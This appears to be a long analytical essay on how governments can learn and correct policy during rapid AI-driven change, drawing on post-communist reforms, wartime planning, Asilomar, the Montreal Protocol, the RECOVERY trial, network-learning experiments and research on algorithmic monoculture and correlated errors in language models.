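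The two studies measure different things, so both could be largely right. Lambert and Schindler examine who was hired up to 2025 and do not rule out large effects of AI on employment. It is harder to attribute the wider gap in 2026 to remote work, which firms had adopted years before. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into routine digital tasks that AI could then do. If so, the decline cannot simply be attributed to remote work or AI alone.

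Popper's problem of separating causes applies here because a pandemic, a rise in interest rates and a new technology all arrived within three years. The remedy also depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler think better management of remote staff could repair the damage they describe, whereas AI would call for more drastic policies. Four years after ChatGPT's release, a government that wanted to help young workers still could not be sure what was causing their problems. The Stanford group now updates its main results every month, so officials will see changes in the gap sooner, but they will not learn the cause any faster.

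### Answering dangers as they emerge

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI could go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. "Country of geniuses" is his phrase for AI that does the work of millions of experts. He thought even the newest policies were at least a year behind the technology.

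He did not think governments should have passed strict laws in 2023 and 2024, because he believed nobody knew then what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Anthropic had found with its own safety policy that, when requirements were fixed in advance, those that turned out to matter little could take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the largest risks were left out. A company can revise its requirements much more easily than a legislature can. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that later rules could draw on the evidence.

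Amodei thought the time for binding rules had come once Claude Mythos Preview showed how dangerous AI could be to computer security. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the others. Governments would be able to block or reverse a release. He accepted that AI might later need controls comparable to those on nuclear materials, but wanted governments to deal with present dangers first and prepare to respond faster to new ones.

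Amodei's proposal is close to piecemeal reform, and it has the same weakness when a harm cannot be undone. The cyber risk became visible while there was still time to act, but the first clear evidence of an AI-designed pathogen might be an outbreak. Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. He also names no measurable sign that would trigger the stricter rules. Without one, each tightening would need a new law, which he thinks takes a legislature years to pass. Readers have reason to examine where he draws the line because his company would have to obey the rules, though so would its competitors.

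The dispute over young workers complicates his proposals on jobs. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Its advantage is that officials can start paying it before economists agree on why the old job disappeared. But it helps only people who already had a job. If firms are responding to AI mainly by not hiring beginners, the people most affected would receive nothing.

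Amodei fears that regulators will be too slow to approve good medicines. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and AI may produce far more candidates than the agencies can handle. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some tests, so that they can switch as soon as the simulations are good enough.

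### Devices that shorten the cycle

**Delegated rules** let ministers or agencies act without a new statute. By 2011 chemists were altering banned drugs faster than the British Parliament could list the new versions, so Parliament let the Home Secretary ban a substance for up to a year while scientists studied it. The government first used this power in April 2012, against the ketamine substitute methoxetamine, and made that ban permanent in February 2013. Each order was quick, but new substances kept coming, and dealing with them one at a time was not enough. In 2016 Parliament passed a general ban on psychoactive substances, with listed exceptions. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar delegated power to add uses to the high-risk list.

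A **sunset clause** makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act and set many of its surveillance powers to expire in December 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of the sixteen expiring sections permanent. One of the other two kept an end date, and the National Security Agency soon began secretly using it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and when the section expired in June 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The end dates forced Congress to decide both times, but it corrected the law only after the public had learned about the programme. An expiry date on an AI law may lead to little more than routine renewal if nobody outside a company can see the evidence.

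In a **regulatory sandbox**, companies test new products on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016. It accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to the first two rounds, and about 90 per cent of those that finished the first round moved on towards a wider launch. These figures show that the sandbox helped firms reach the market, but they are much weaker evidence that the regulator caught harms it would otherwise have missed, since harms that take many customers or many years to emerge do not appear in a small, short trial. The Omnibus provides for an EU-level sandbox for AI, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, but that sandbox is too new to have results.

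**Threshold rules** take effect when some measurement passes a set level, so legislators can decide on a response in advance. Since 1970, American states have had to extend unemployment benefits when unemployment among insured workers is both high and well above its level in the previous two years. In spring 2020 this happened in most states within months, without a new vote. After the 2008 financial crisis, however, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer far enough above its level in the previous two years, and in December 2010 Congress had to let states compare it with a third earlier year. A slow, permanent loss of jobs to AI could fail to trigger the rule for the same reason.

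Illinois's audit law also has a revenue threshold, so it can cover new companies as they grow large without further legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer that first qualifies after the law's start date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger because a small company could train a dangerous model. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Training computation is more closely related to capability, but developers have since found ways to improve models by letting them reason longer when they answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

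A threshold based on measured capability would avoid both problems, but only if the measurement keeps up with the models. Suppose a legislature had passed a law in early 2026 requiring extra safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours. METR's tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so until METR had longer tasks, nobody could have said whether a new model had reached the threshold.

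## Fast, large reforms in the past

Legislators took more than three years over the AI Act, but governments have sometimes changed far more in far less time. On 1 January 1990, Poland freed most of its prices, cut subsidies, opened itself to foreign trade and made its currency exchangeable. Over the next few years, more than twenty other countries gave up central planning, some quickly and some slowly. If people can learn only by changing one thing at a time, the countries that changed many things at once should have done worst. Economists have argued for more than thirty years about whether they did.

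### The case for changing everything at once

David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs advised Solidarity, the movement that led Poland's first non-communist government. In *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe* (1990), they wrote that the region's history had already shown the failings of a piecemeal approach. In the 1980s, the communist governments of Poland and Hungary had gradually loosened planning. State firms gained more freedom over wages and investment but faced no real competition, so they overspent. Managers opened private companies, sold them scarce goods at the low official price, and resold the goods on the black market.

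David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs called the transition from central planning to a market economy "a seamless web". Firms cannot compete sensibly until prices reflect scarcity, and prices cannot do that while shortages persist and importers have to queue for foreign currency. Ending the shortages takes tight credit, which forces some firms to close, but nobody can tell which firms should close until prices are realistic. A government that made only one of these changes would get a bad result and learn little from it.

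Supporters of rapid reform also argued that a new government has the most support at the start, and that if it delays, workers, managers and officials in declining industries will join forces to block the remaining reforms. They added that the officials it inherits have spent their careers running a planned economy, so it should choose policies simple enough for them to carry out.

Even so, Lipton and Sachs thought that privatisation would take many years, and they wanted to control wages in state firms in the meantime.

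Lipton and Sachs also warned that the official statistics would mislead reformers. Suppose that shops receive 100 units of goods at an official price of 1, and people try to spend 125. The excess is a fifth of total spending, so in their model people waste time worth a fifth of the goods by queuing, which leaves a net benefit of 80. If the government brings spending down to 100, the queues disappear and the benefit rises to 100. But income divided by official prices, the usual measure of real income, falls from 125 to 100. A careful reformer who compared expected with actual results would see a 20 per cent loss and might cancel a policy that was working.

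Some results came quickly. Polish prices rose by about 80 per cent in January 1990 and by about 4 per cent in March. Recorded output fell by more than a sixth over two years, and growth returned in 1992. In his Tanner Lectures, with five years of evidence, Sachs called "shock therapy" a misleading name for the strategy and thought the strategy was succeeding. Polish voters were less satisfied, and in September 1993 they voted in parties descended from the old regime, which slowed privatisation but kept the market economy. The public could still vote out the people responsible for a very large and fast reform.

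### Murrell's objection from Popper

In *Conservative Political Philosophy and the Strategy of Economic Transition* (1992) and the papers collected as *An Antidote to Shock Therapy*, Peter Murrell, an economist at the University of Maryland, applied Popper's contrast between utopian and piecemeal engineering to these programmes. He thought the rapid reformers were utopian engineers, even though they wanted capitalism. They chose each policy for its place in the final design, cleared away old institutions before new ones existed, and valued steps for being irreversible.

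One of his two main arguments builds on Popper's point that planners know too little. Most ways to rearrange a society would make it worse, so following a blueprint probably would too.

The other argument rests on a distinction that Murrell borrowed from the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, between technical knowledge, which people can write down and teach, and practical knowledge, which they gain only by doing. A parliament can quickly copy another country's commercial code, but not the habits of the judges and lawyers who make the code work. Murrell cites an estimate that a bank examiner in the United States needs five years of training. Small changes leave most practical knowledge usable, whereas a complete reconstruction makes much of it useless just when people need it.

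He therefore wanted governments to keep some old controls on state firms for a time, while new private firms grew alongside them. He thought events had begun to support his view. By June 1991 Poland had privatised only six state companies by the methods its reformers preferred, and about 100 through the employee buyouts they had dismissed. The trading bloc of communist countries had collapsed early that year, and governments were already arranging barter deals to replace it, such as a Soviet–Hungarian exchange of food and buses for raw materials.

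His strongest example was East Germany, which adopted West German laws, institutions and currency almost overnight and suffered what he called the largest economic disaster in Europe since the war. But speed may not have been to blame. The currency union of July 1990 converted most wages at one West German mark per East German mark, which left factories with costs they could not cover. A slower transition at the same exchange rate might have done as much damage.

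Murrell's bad-bet argument also has a weakness that he partly acknowledges. It assumes that existing institutions have survived because they serve people at least somewhat, and he says that institutions built from a blueprint probably don't meet this condition. Central planning was built from a blueprint, so the argument probably doesn't cover it. The argument from practical knowledge is safer, because people who have worked under bad institutions for forty years still know how to keep basic services running.

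### China's two tracks

China took the route Murrell preferred. In 1978, farmers in a few poor villages in Anhui province began dividing collective land among households, against the rules. Harvests improved, local officials protected the arrangement, and the national leadership spread it. By 1984 nearly all rural households farmed this way. Murrell points out that the leaders had no grand plan and approved an experiment that others had already run.

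In industry, China kept the plan and let a market grow around it. A steel mill still delivered its quota at the official price but could sell anything extra for whatever buyers would pay. Because quotas stayed roughly fixed while output grew, the planned share of the economy shrank without anyone abolishing the plan. Customers who relied on cheap planned steel could still buy it, which reduced opposition, and officials could watch the market price for years before they gave up the planned one. Dewatripont and Roland's model of reforms that governments can reverse early describes this approach well.

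China's two-price system led to the same kind of corruption as the Polish and Hungarian reforms, since anyone with access to goods at the planned price could resell them at the higher market price. When the leaders announced in the summer of 1988 that they would free the remaining prices quickly, people rushed to withdraw their savings and stock up on goods, and the government retreated within weeks. Anger over corruption and inflation helped bring about the protests of 1989, which the army crushed. China corrected economic mistakes piecemeal, but it did not allow the public criticism that Popper thought piecemeal reform needed.

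Poland could not simply have copied China's reforms. About 70 per cent of Chinese workers were on farms in 1978, and letting them work for themselves produced a large early gain. According to Lipton and Sachs, agriculture employed 29 per cent of Polish workers in 1987, and private farmers already held 77 per cent of the arable land.

### What the growth figures can settle

In *25 Years of Reforms in Ex-Communist Countries*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy (2016) make the fullest case for rapid reform. They use an index from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development that runs from 1, for an unreformed planned economy, to 4.3, for an industrialised market economy. They generally count a country as a rapid reformer if its score rose by at least one point in the first three or four years. The rapid reformers had shorter recessions, recovered earlier,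 and ended up with higher incomes and better scores on the United Nations Human Development Index. They also had better institutions after 25 years, although it was the gradualists who had wanted to build institutions first.

The way countries are classified explains part of the rapid reformers' apparent success. Russia's score rose almost as steeply as Poland's between 1991 and 1994, but opponents forced out Yegor Gaidar, who led the reforms, and later governments reversed part of what he had done. Havrylyshyn and colleagues therefore label Russia an "aborted big-bang". The label is fair, but it means the successful group contains only countries whose politics allowed rapid reform to continue, and the same political conditions probably helped their economies. Havrylyshyn and colleagues themselves suggest that leaders committed to markets were also committed to good institutions. If so, speed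 may have been partly a sign of good government, which would have brought growth anyway.

Godoy and Stiglitz (2006), in *Growth, Initial Conditions, Law and Speed of Privatization in Transition Countries*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ownership. Looking at growth eleven years into the transition, they found that countries that privatised faster grew more slowly, and that good legal institutions mattered a great deal. They criticised earlier studies for confusing the speed of privatisation with its level. If one country sold 60 per cent of its firms in two years and another took ten years to do the same, a study that recorded only the level would miss the difference in speed.

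Other researchers disagree even about privatisation. In *Methods of privatization and economic growth in transition economies* (2007), Bennett, Estrin and Urga compared methods across 23 countries between 1990 and 2003. Only voucher privatisation, in which governments distribute shares in state firms to citizens, was associated with faster growth. They speculate that its speed was the reason.

*Does Reform Work?* (Babetskii and Campos 2007) collected the estimates from 43 such studies. About a third found that reform significantly raised growth, a third that it significantly lowered growth, and a third found no significant effect. Studies that accounted for institutions and starting conditions were less likely to find a benefit. *Structural Reforms and Economic Growth*, a later review by Babecký and Havránek of 60 studies covering 26 countries, found that a typical reform did considerable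 damage in the short run and brought strong gains in the long run. That would explain some of the disagreement, since a study that ends in 1996 covers mostly the period of damage. A government judging its own reform after two years would also have seen little except losses.

These studies cannot settle the question, mainly because countries started from such different conditions. Estonia, which reformed quickly and prospered, had been an independent market economy until 1940, lies across a narrow sea from Finland, and could hope to join the European Union. Turkmenistan, which hardly reformed at all, had none of these advantages. A statistical model can separate the effect of speed from that of geography only if enough well-placed countries reformed slowly and enough badly placed ones reformed fast, and there were few of either. Causation can also run the other way, because a government finds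 it easier to keep reforming when its economy is recovering. Havrylyshyn's review of the first decade, *Recovery and Growth in Transition* (2001), found broad agreement on which reforms a country needed but much less on their order.

The figures fit better with a distinction between reforms that can be corrected quickly and reforms that are hard to undo than with the claim that changing many things at once fails. A government that frees prices sees the first effects within weeks and can bring the controls back if it has to, but it cannot easily recover oil companies it has given away. In 1995 Russia borrowed from a few well-connected banks against shares in some of its most valuable companies and never repaid the loans. The lenders kept the shares and used their wealth to influence the governments that might have corrected the mistake. Poland freed prices quickly but was slow to privatize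 large firms, so supporters of both fast and gradual reform can cite it as evidence.

### Planning a war in an open society

The post-communist countries were abandoning planning, whereas Britain and the United States adopted it during the Second World War and then mostly gave it up.

On 22 May 1940, as German troops reached the Channel coast, the British Parliament took one day to pass a law that let ministers direct any person and any property in the country. Over the next two years officials rationed food and clothing, forbade workers to leave essential jobs, and conscripted unmarried women in their twenties. Aircraft factories raised output from about 8,000 planes in 1939 to about 26,000 in 1944.

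MPs kept criticising the government while it did this. A debate on the failed Norwegian campaign brought down Neville Chamberlain in May 1940. In July 1942 opponents of Winston Churchill forced a vote on his direction of the war, which he won by 475 votes to 25. Voters removed him in July 1945, before Japan surrendered.

Wartime planners had advantages that peacetime planners lack. Nearly everyone agreed on the aim, and the government could count aircraft and ships every month. Planners also knew from their country's recent past what a normal economy looked like, and they meant to return to one.

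Several features made the system easy to dismantle. Parliament had limited the emergency law of 1939 to one year, and both Houses had to ask for each extension. It lapsed in February 1946. Private owners kept most of their factories and worked to government orders, so ministers could end much of the plan by cancelling contracts. The war lasted only six years, so managers, shopkeepers and customers all remembered how to do business without officials.

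The United States dismantled its controls faster. Its War Production Board stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942, and Ford was making them again in July 1945. Federal spending fell from more than 40 per cent of national output in 1944 to under 15 per cent in 1947, while unemployment stayed around 4 per cent.

Not all wartime controls ended with the war. Britain began rationing bread in 1946 and rationed meat until 1954. Both countries kept the wartime practice of deducting income tax from wages. Some of the damage was permanent. In 1942 the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from their homes on the west coast, and many lost farms and businesses. Free criticism did little to protect this minority, whom most voters feared. Congress apologised and paid compensation in 1988.

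Even planning that covers almost everything can be temporary. But the British planners had an end date, a shared aim and a working society to go back to. Whether other large transitions need a single plan is a separate question.

### Restricting a danger before anyone can measure it

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and spread irreversibly. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

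About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under safeguards matched to the risk. They proposed sealed laboratories for the more dangerous experiments, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on these proposals in June 1976 and banned a few kinds of experiment.

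NIH scientists then tested the fear directly. In a high-security laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 and again over the following years, until most experiments needed no advance approval. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

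Gans's objection to waiting, that people learn about harms only from use, has less force here, because scientists could safely run the informative experiment in a sealed room. The pause was also easy to keep, because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most depended on the same few funders. It delayed promising research but did not close any factories. However, it did not bind everyone, and in the same years the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a programme to apply the new genetics to biological weapons.

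Protecting the ozone layer was harder, because a large industry already depended on the chemicals that damaged it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

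The Montreal Protocol's first targets were modest and would not have stopped chlorine from rising in the upper atmosphere. Richer countries had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20 per cent by 1993 and halve it by 1998. But the treaty required regular scientific reviews, and it let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered without each country having to ratify the change. In 1990 the members agreed to end production of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

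The Montreal Protocol shows how people can correct a policy when its final result is decades away. CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 state only in the 2060s. Governments could not wait for that, so they monitored production and the amount of each chemical in the air. They could trust these early signs because chemists already understood how CFCs destroy ozone. In 2018 scientists reported that one of the banned CFCs was declining more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. By 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

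Thirteen years passed between the first warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol, and another eight before the richer countries stopped producing CFCs. The ozone layer thinned slowly enough that the reform still worked despite the delay. In the cycle model, a harm that doubled every four months would have grown more than 500 billion-fold in those first thirteen years.

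### How the RECOVERY trial shortened learning

In March 2020, doctors had no proven treatment for COVID-19. Many gave patients whatever drugs seemed plausible but learned little, because they could not know how the same patients would have done without them. On 28 March, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised emergency use of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on weak evidence.

Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford designed a trial called RECOVERY to avoid this. They wrote the first plan on 10 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. By June the trial had enrolled more than 11,000 people, and it eventually ran in 176 British hospitals. Hospital staff entered a few details on a website, which assigned each patient at random to usual care or to one of several existing drugs.

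On 5 June 2020, investigators running Britain's RECOVERY trial announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients in hospital with Covid-19. In the final figures, 27 per cent of patients who received it died within 28 days, against 25 per cent of those who did not. The American regulator withdrew the drug's emergency authorisation on 15 June. The next day the investigators reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives, and British hospitals could use it immediately. Among patients on ventilators, 29 per cent of those given dexamethasone died, compared with 41 per cent of those given usual care. Among patients who needed no oxygen, deaths were slightly higher with the drug, though this could have been chance. A doctor treating a few dozen people could not have detected these differences between groups.

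No one could shorten the 28 days needed to observe each patient, so the investigators saved time mainly on the rest of the trial. Ethics committees and regulators approved it in days. One group of patients on usual care served as the comparison for several drugs. The main outcome was death within 28 days, which hospitals recorded anyway, and staff collected almost no other data.

Even this was too slow for the first wave. Infections were doubling every few days in March, and about 40,000 people in Britain died before the dexamethasone result. The finding was so valuable because lockdowns had slowed the epidemic and because later waves followed. Faster learning and slower spread worked together, whereas the cycle model treats them as substitutes.

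### Where rapid AI change differs

Each of these societies had something fixed to guide its reforms. The table compares this with the situation reformers would face if AI changed society very quickly.

| Case | First clear results | What reformers could rely on | Under rapid AI change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1990 | Weeks for prices, years for growth | Working market economies next door | No society to copy |
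| Wartime Britain | Monthly production figures | An agreed aim and a remembered peacetime economy | No agreed aim and no date when it ends |
| Recombinant DNA | About four years | Few laboratories, with shared funders | Many users, and developers in competition |
| Montreal Protocol | A few years for chemicals in the air | A few known substances and a slow harm | Many harms at once, some of them fast |
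| RECOVERY | Under three months | One disease and an outcome that took 28 days | Some outcomes take years, and the systems change during the trial |

The biggest weakness in the argument for leaping is that governments adapting to AI have no model to copy. Lipton and Sachs could recommend a jump for Poland because its destination was known. They advised Eastern Europe to build the institutions that all Western European countries shared, and to choose between varieties of capitalism later. A government that rebuilt its schools, courts and labour market around AI systems in one year would be working from theory alone, which was Murrell's complaint about schemes for mass privatisation.

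Going back would also be harder than it was in 1945. British shopkeepers had been away from ordinary trade for six years, and their customers still wanted it. A firm that has used AI for six years may, like the hospital that dismissed its radiologists, no longer have the people to do the work without it.

The methods that worked best for learning would answer some questions about AI but not others. A government could test an AI system for sorting benefit claims much as RECOVERY tested dexamethasone, by assigning offices at random and counting wrong refusals after three months. But the supplier might replace the model twice before the trial ended, and the results, though reliable, would then apply to a system no longer in use. Officials could keep the same version throughout the trial if the supplier agreed to keep running it. Random assignment could not show what happens when every office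 in the country uses the same system, because there would be no other offices to compare.

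## Parallel local experiments and the effect of shared AI models

An office that uses an AI system can learn the system's effects by comparing itself with an office that works differently. Places that try different policies at the same time can make the same kind of comparison, often without anyone planning an experiment. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the old rate. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase, and found no sign that it had reduced employment in New Jersey. The economy was weak in both states, so the comparison largely removed the effect of that weakness. Other economists disputed the finding, but they too compared New Jersey with Pennsylvania.

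Comparisons like this help with Popper's problem of separating causes. During an upheaval, a government learns little by comparing this year with last year, and more by comparing itself with a neighbour that went through the same upheaval under different rules. This works less well if AI affects the two places differently, as it might if one has many call centres and the other many farms.

When one place tries a bad policy, other places escape the damage and can learn from the mistake. The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish audits of them for bias. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Because employers could decide whether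 the law covered their tools, the researchers could not tell who was breaking it. Other legislatures can now avoid this mistake. But some harms from AI cross borders. If one state let a company publish software that helped people make a pathogen, everyone else would share the risk.

Parallel trials can also save time without requiring any region to take a larger step than it would have taken alone. In the cycle model, there were about 40 months to repair a harm that doubled every four months. If a correction cycle takes 18 months and each remedy has a one-in-three chance of working, a country that tries one remedy after another has time for two, and a 56 per cent chance that at least one works. If six regions each try a different remedy during the first 18 months, the chance that at least one works is 91 per cent, and the other regions have the next 18 months to copy it.

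Running experiments in parallel does not shorten the 18 months. If six regions gave young children AI tutors, all six would still have to wait for the children to grow up. If a cycle took 36 months, the regions whose remedies had failed would have only four months left to copy the one that worked.

The calculation also assumes that the six regions try different remedies. If there is an even chance that all six choose the same one, the chance of finding a remedy that works falls from 91 to 62 per cent. Regions might choose the same remedy because they copy one another too soon, or because they all take advice from the same source.

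### How quickly places should copy one another

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman published a simulation of 100 agents searching for the best solution to a problem. Each solution was a string of digits, and how much one digit contributed depended on several others, so there were many fairly good solutions that no single change could improve. In each round, an agent copied the best solution among its contacts if that was better than its own. Otherwise it changed one digit and kept the change if it improved the solution.

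When every agent could see every other agent's solution, good solutions spread fast and the group did well at first. But soon everyone held the same solution and had nothing better to copy. Groups in which agents could see only a few neighbours' solutions improved more slowly but did better in the end, because different parts of the group kept working on different solutions.

An experiment with people gave the opposite result. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online sessions in which groups of 16, each connected in one of eight different networks, searched a map for the most valuable spot. Groups in the networks that spread information quickly did better, even though the researchers had designed the map to favour the slower networks.

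*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) found strong evidence that partial isolation helps groups build on their discoveries. Groups of six had 72 attempts each to develop a remedy against an imaginary virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Some mixtures produced a new ingredient, which made further discoveries possible along one of two paths. After three discoveries on one path, players could go further only by combining what they had found there with the third discovery on the other path.

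In the fully connected groups, all six players saw one another's remedies after every attempt. None of these groups made the third discovery on both paths. The partially connected groups worked as three pairs, with occasional visits between pairs from the 36th attempt. Seven of these twelve groups made both discoveries, and all seven went on to combine them. In three of the five groups that failed, all the pairs happened to follow the same path, so separating them produced no variety.

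Derex and Boyd attribute their disagreement with Mason and Watts to the kind of problem each study used. On the map, a player stuck at a mediocre spot could jump to any other in one move. In the remedy game, a player who had gone far along one path would have lost points for a long time after switching to the other. Many reforms are more like the remedy game. For example, a country that has built its pensions around private accounts cannot try a state scheme for a year.

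The effect of network structure also depends on how people copy. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated 100 agents in ten different networks and changed only the copying rule. When agents copied the most successful of their contacts, poorly connected networks did better, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. When agents copied the most common solution among a few contacts, well-connected networks did better. Mason and Watts's players seem to have followed something like the second rule, because they were much more likely to copy a solution if several of their contacts already had it.

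*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) distinguishes copying a neighbour's solution from asking the neighbour for ideas about one's own. In simulated groups of 16, agents arranged in a line did better when they mostly copied, while fully connected agents did better when they mostly exchanged ideas. Copying raised the average solution but made the group's best solution worse than if everyone had worked alone. Well-connected groups could get both benefits by exchanging ideas first and copying later.

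Real people do not always follow the same rules as the simulated agents, but at least one experiment with experts supports the case for looser connections. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 data-science competitions in which participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. The groups whose networks spread information slowly consistently found better models. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, found that members of tightly knit clusters in 16-person networks gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories.

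Together, these studies suggest that governments should publish the results of their reforms at once and discuss them freely, but let several different reforms run for a while before they all adopt the one that looks best. Rapid change weakens that advice because the benefits of looser connections come late. In the remedy game, the fully connected groups were ahead for about the first half. A region that expects a different problem in two years may do better to copy a decent policy now.

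Legislatures probably copy one another too slowly to settle on one policy early. Illinois took until 2026 to enact the outside audits that California's legislature had voted for in 2024. Schools and companies are more at risk of settling early, because thousands of them can buy the same product in a month. Places could also arrive at the same policy without copying one another if their officials ask the same AI model the same question.

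### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar AI models. Its obvious danger is that one flaw can cause failures everywhere at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether it can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. Each firm's evaluators make their own mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. One firm, chosen at random, hires first.

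In an invented example, one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally poor. A firm's own evaluators rank the excellent candidate first half of the time, second a quarter of the time and last a quarter of the time. The algorithm ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, and second or last 20 per cent of the time each. The algorithm is therefore the better tool for a firm if no other firm uses it.

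| Who uses what | Chance that each firm hires her | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | about 41 per cent each | about 81 per cent |
| One uses the algorithm, one its own evaluators | 47.5 per cent with the algorithm, 37.5 per cent without | 85 per cent |
| Both use the algorithm | 40 per cent each | 80 per cent |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Switching from evaluators to the algorithm raises a firm's chance from 41 to 47.5 per cent if its rival uses evaluators, and from 37.5 to 40 per cent if its rival already uses the algorithm. So both switch, and each ends up with a 40 per cent chance, slightly worse than the 41 per cent if neither had switched.

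When two firms use the same ranking algorithm, the second to hire doesn't get an independent judgment of the candidates. Suppose the algorithm wrongly ranks a poor candidate first, and the first firm hires him. The second firm then hires the excellent candidate only half the time. Independent evaluators would choose her 62.5 per cent of the time, because their mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

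The loss in this example is small, and later work suggests that it often is. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that making a shared tool available lowers welfare only modestly when firms can choose rationally whether to adopt it. In the paper's simulations, a shared algorithm that averages the estimates every firm would have made separately can match or beat separate judgements because it uses everyone's information. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that the risk there is not grave. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to the algorithm's output. A firm might, for instance, approach candidates it expects its rivals to overlook.

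These results are more encouraging for hiring than for reform. Two firms cannot both hire the same person, but any number of cities can adopt the same good law, so the size of the loss in a hiring market is little help in estimating the loss from identical laws. The same incentive does apply to reform, since each user can have a good reason to choose the shared tool even if everyone would benefit from variety.

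Averaging also has a drawback that matters more in reform than in hiring. Suppose fifty cities ask one excellent model how schools should treat homework written with AI, and all adopt its answer. Most will probably start with a better policy than they would have devised alone. But if the answer is wrong, no city will have a different policy to compare it with, and people may mistake the bad results for an unavoidable effect of AI.

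### How similar AI models are

Buying from different companies would solve the problem if their models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring how often two models agreed on questions they both got wrong. Agreement on right answers would have been weak evidence, because any two accurate models agree on most questions.

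Kim and colleagues' smaller collection of multiple-choice tests covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a collection of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

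Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is much more tempting than the others, or the answer key contains a mistake, even models with nothing in common will tend to agree. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On some, every model chose the same wrong answer, but on others their answers were spread almost as widely as chance would predict.

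The questions cannot explain why some pairs of models agree more than others. In the larger collection, models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Developers have since replaced the tested models with much better ones. If the pattern has continued, the newer models make fewer errors, but those errors are more alike.

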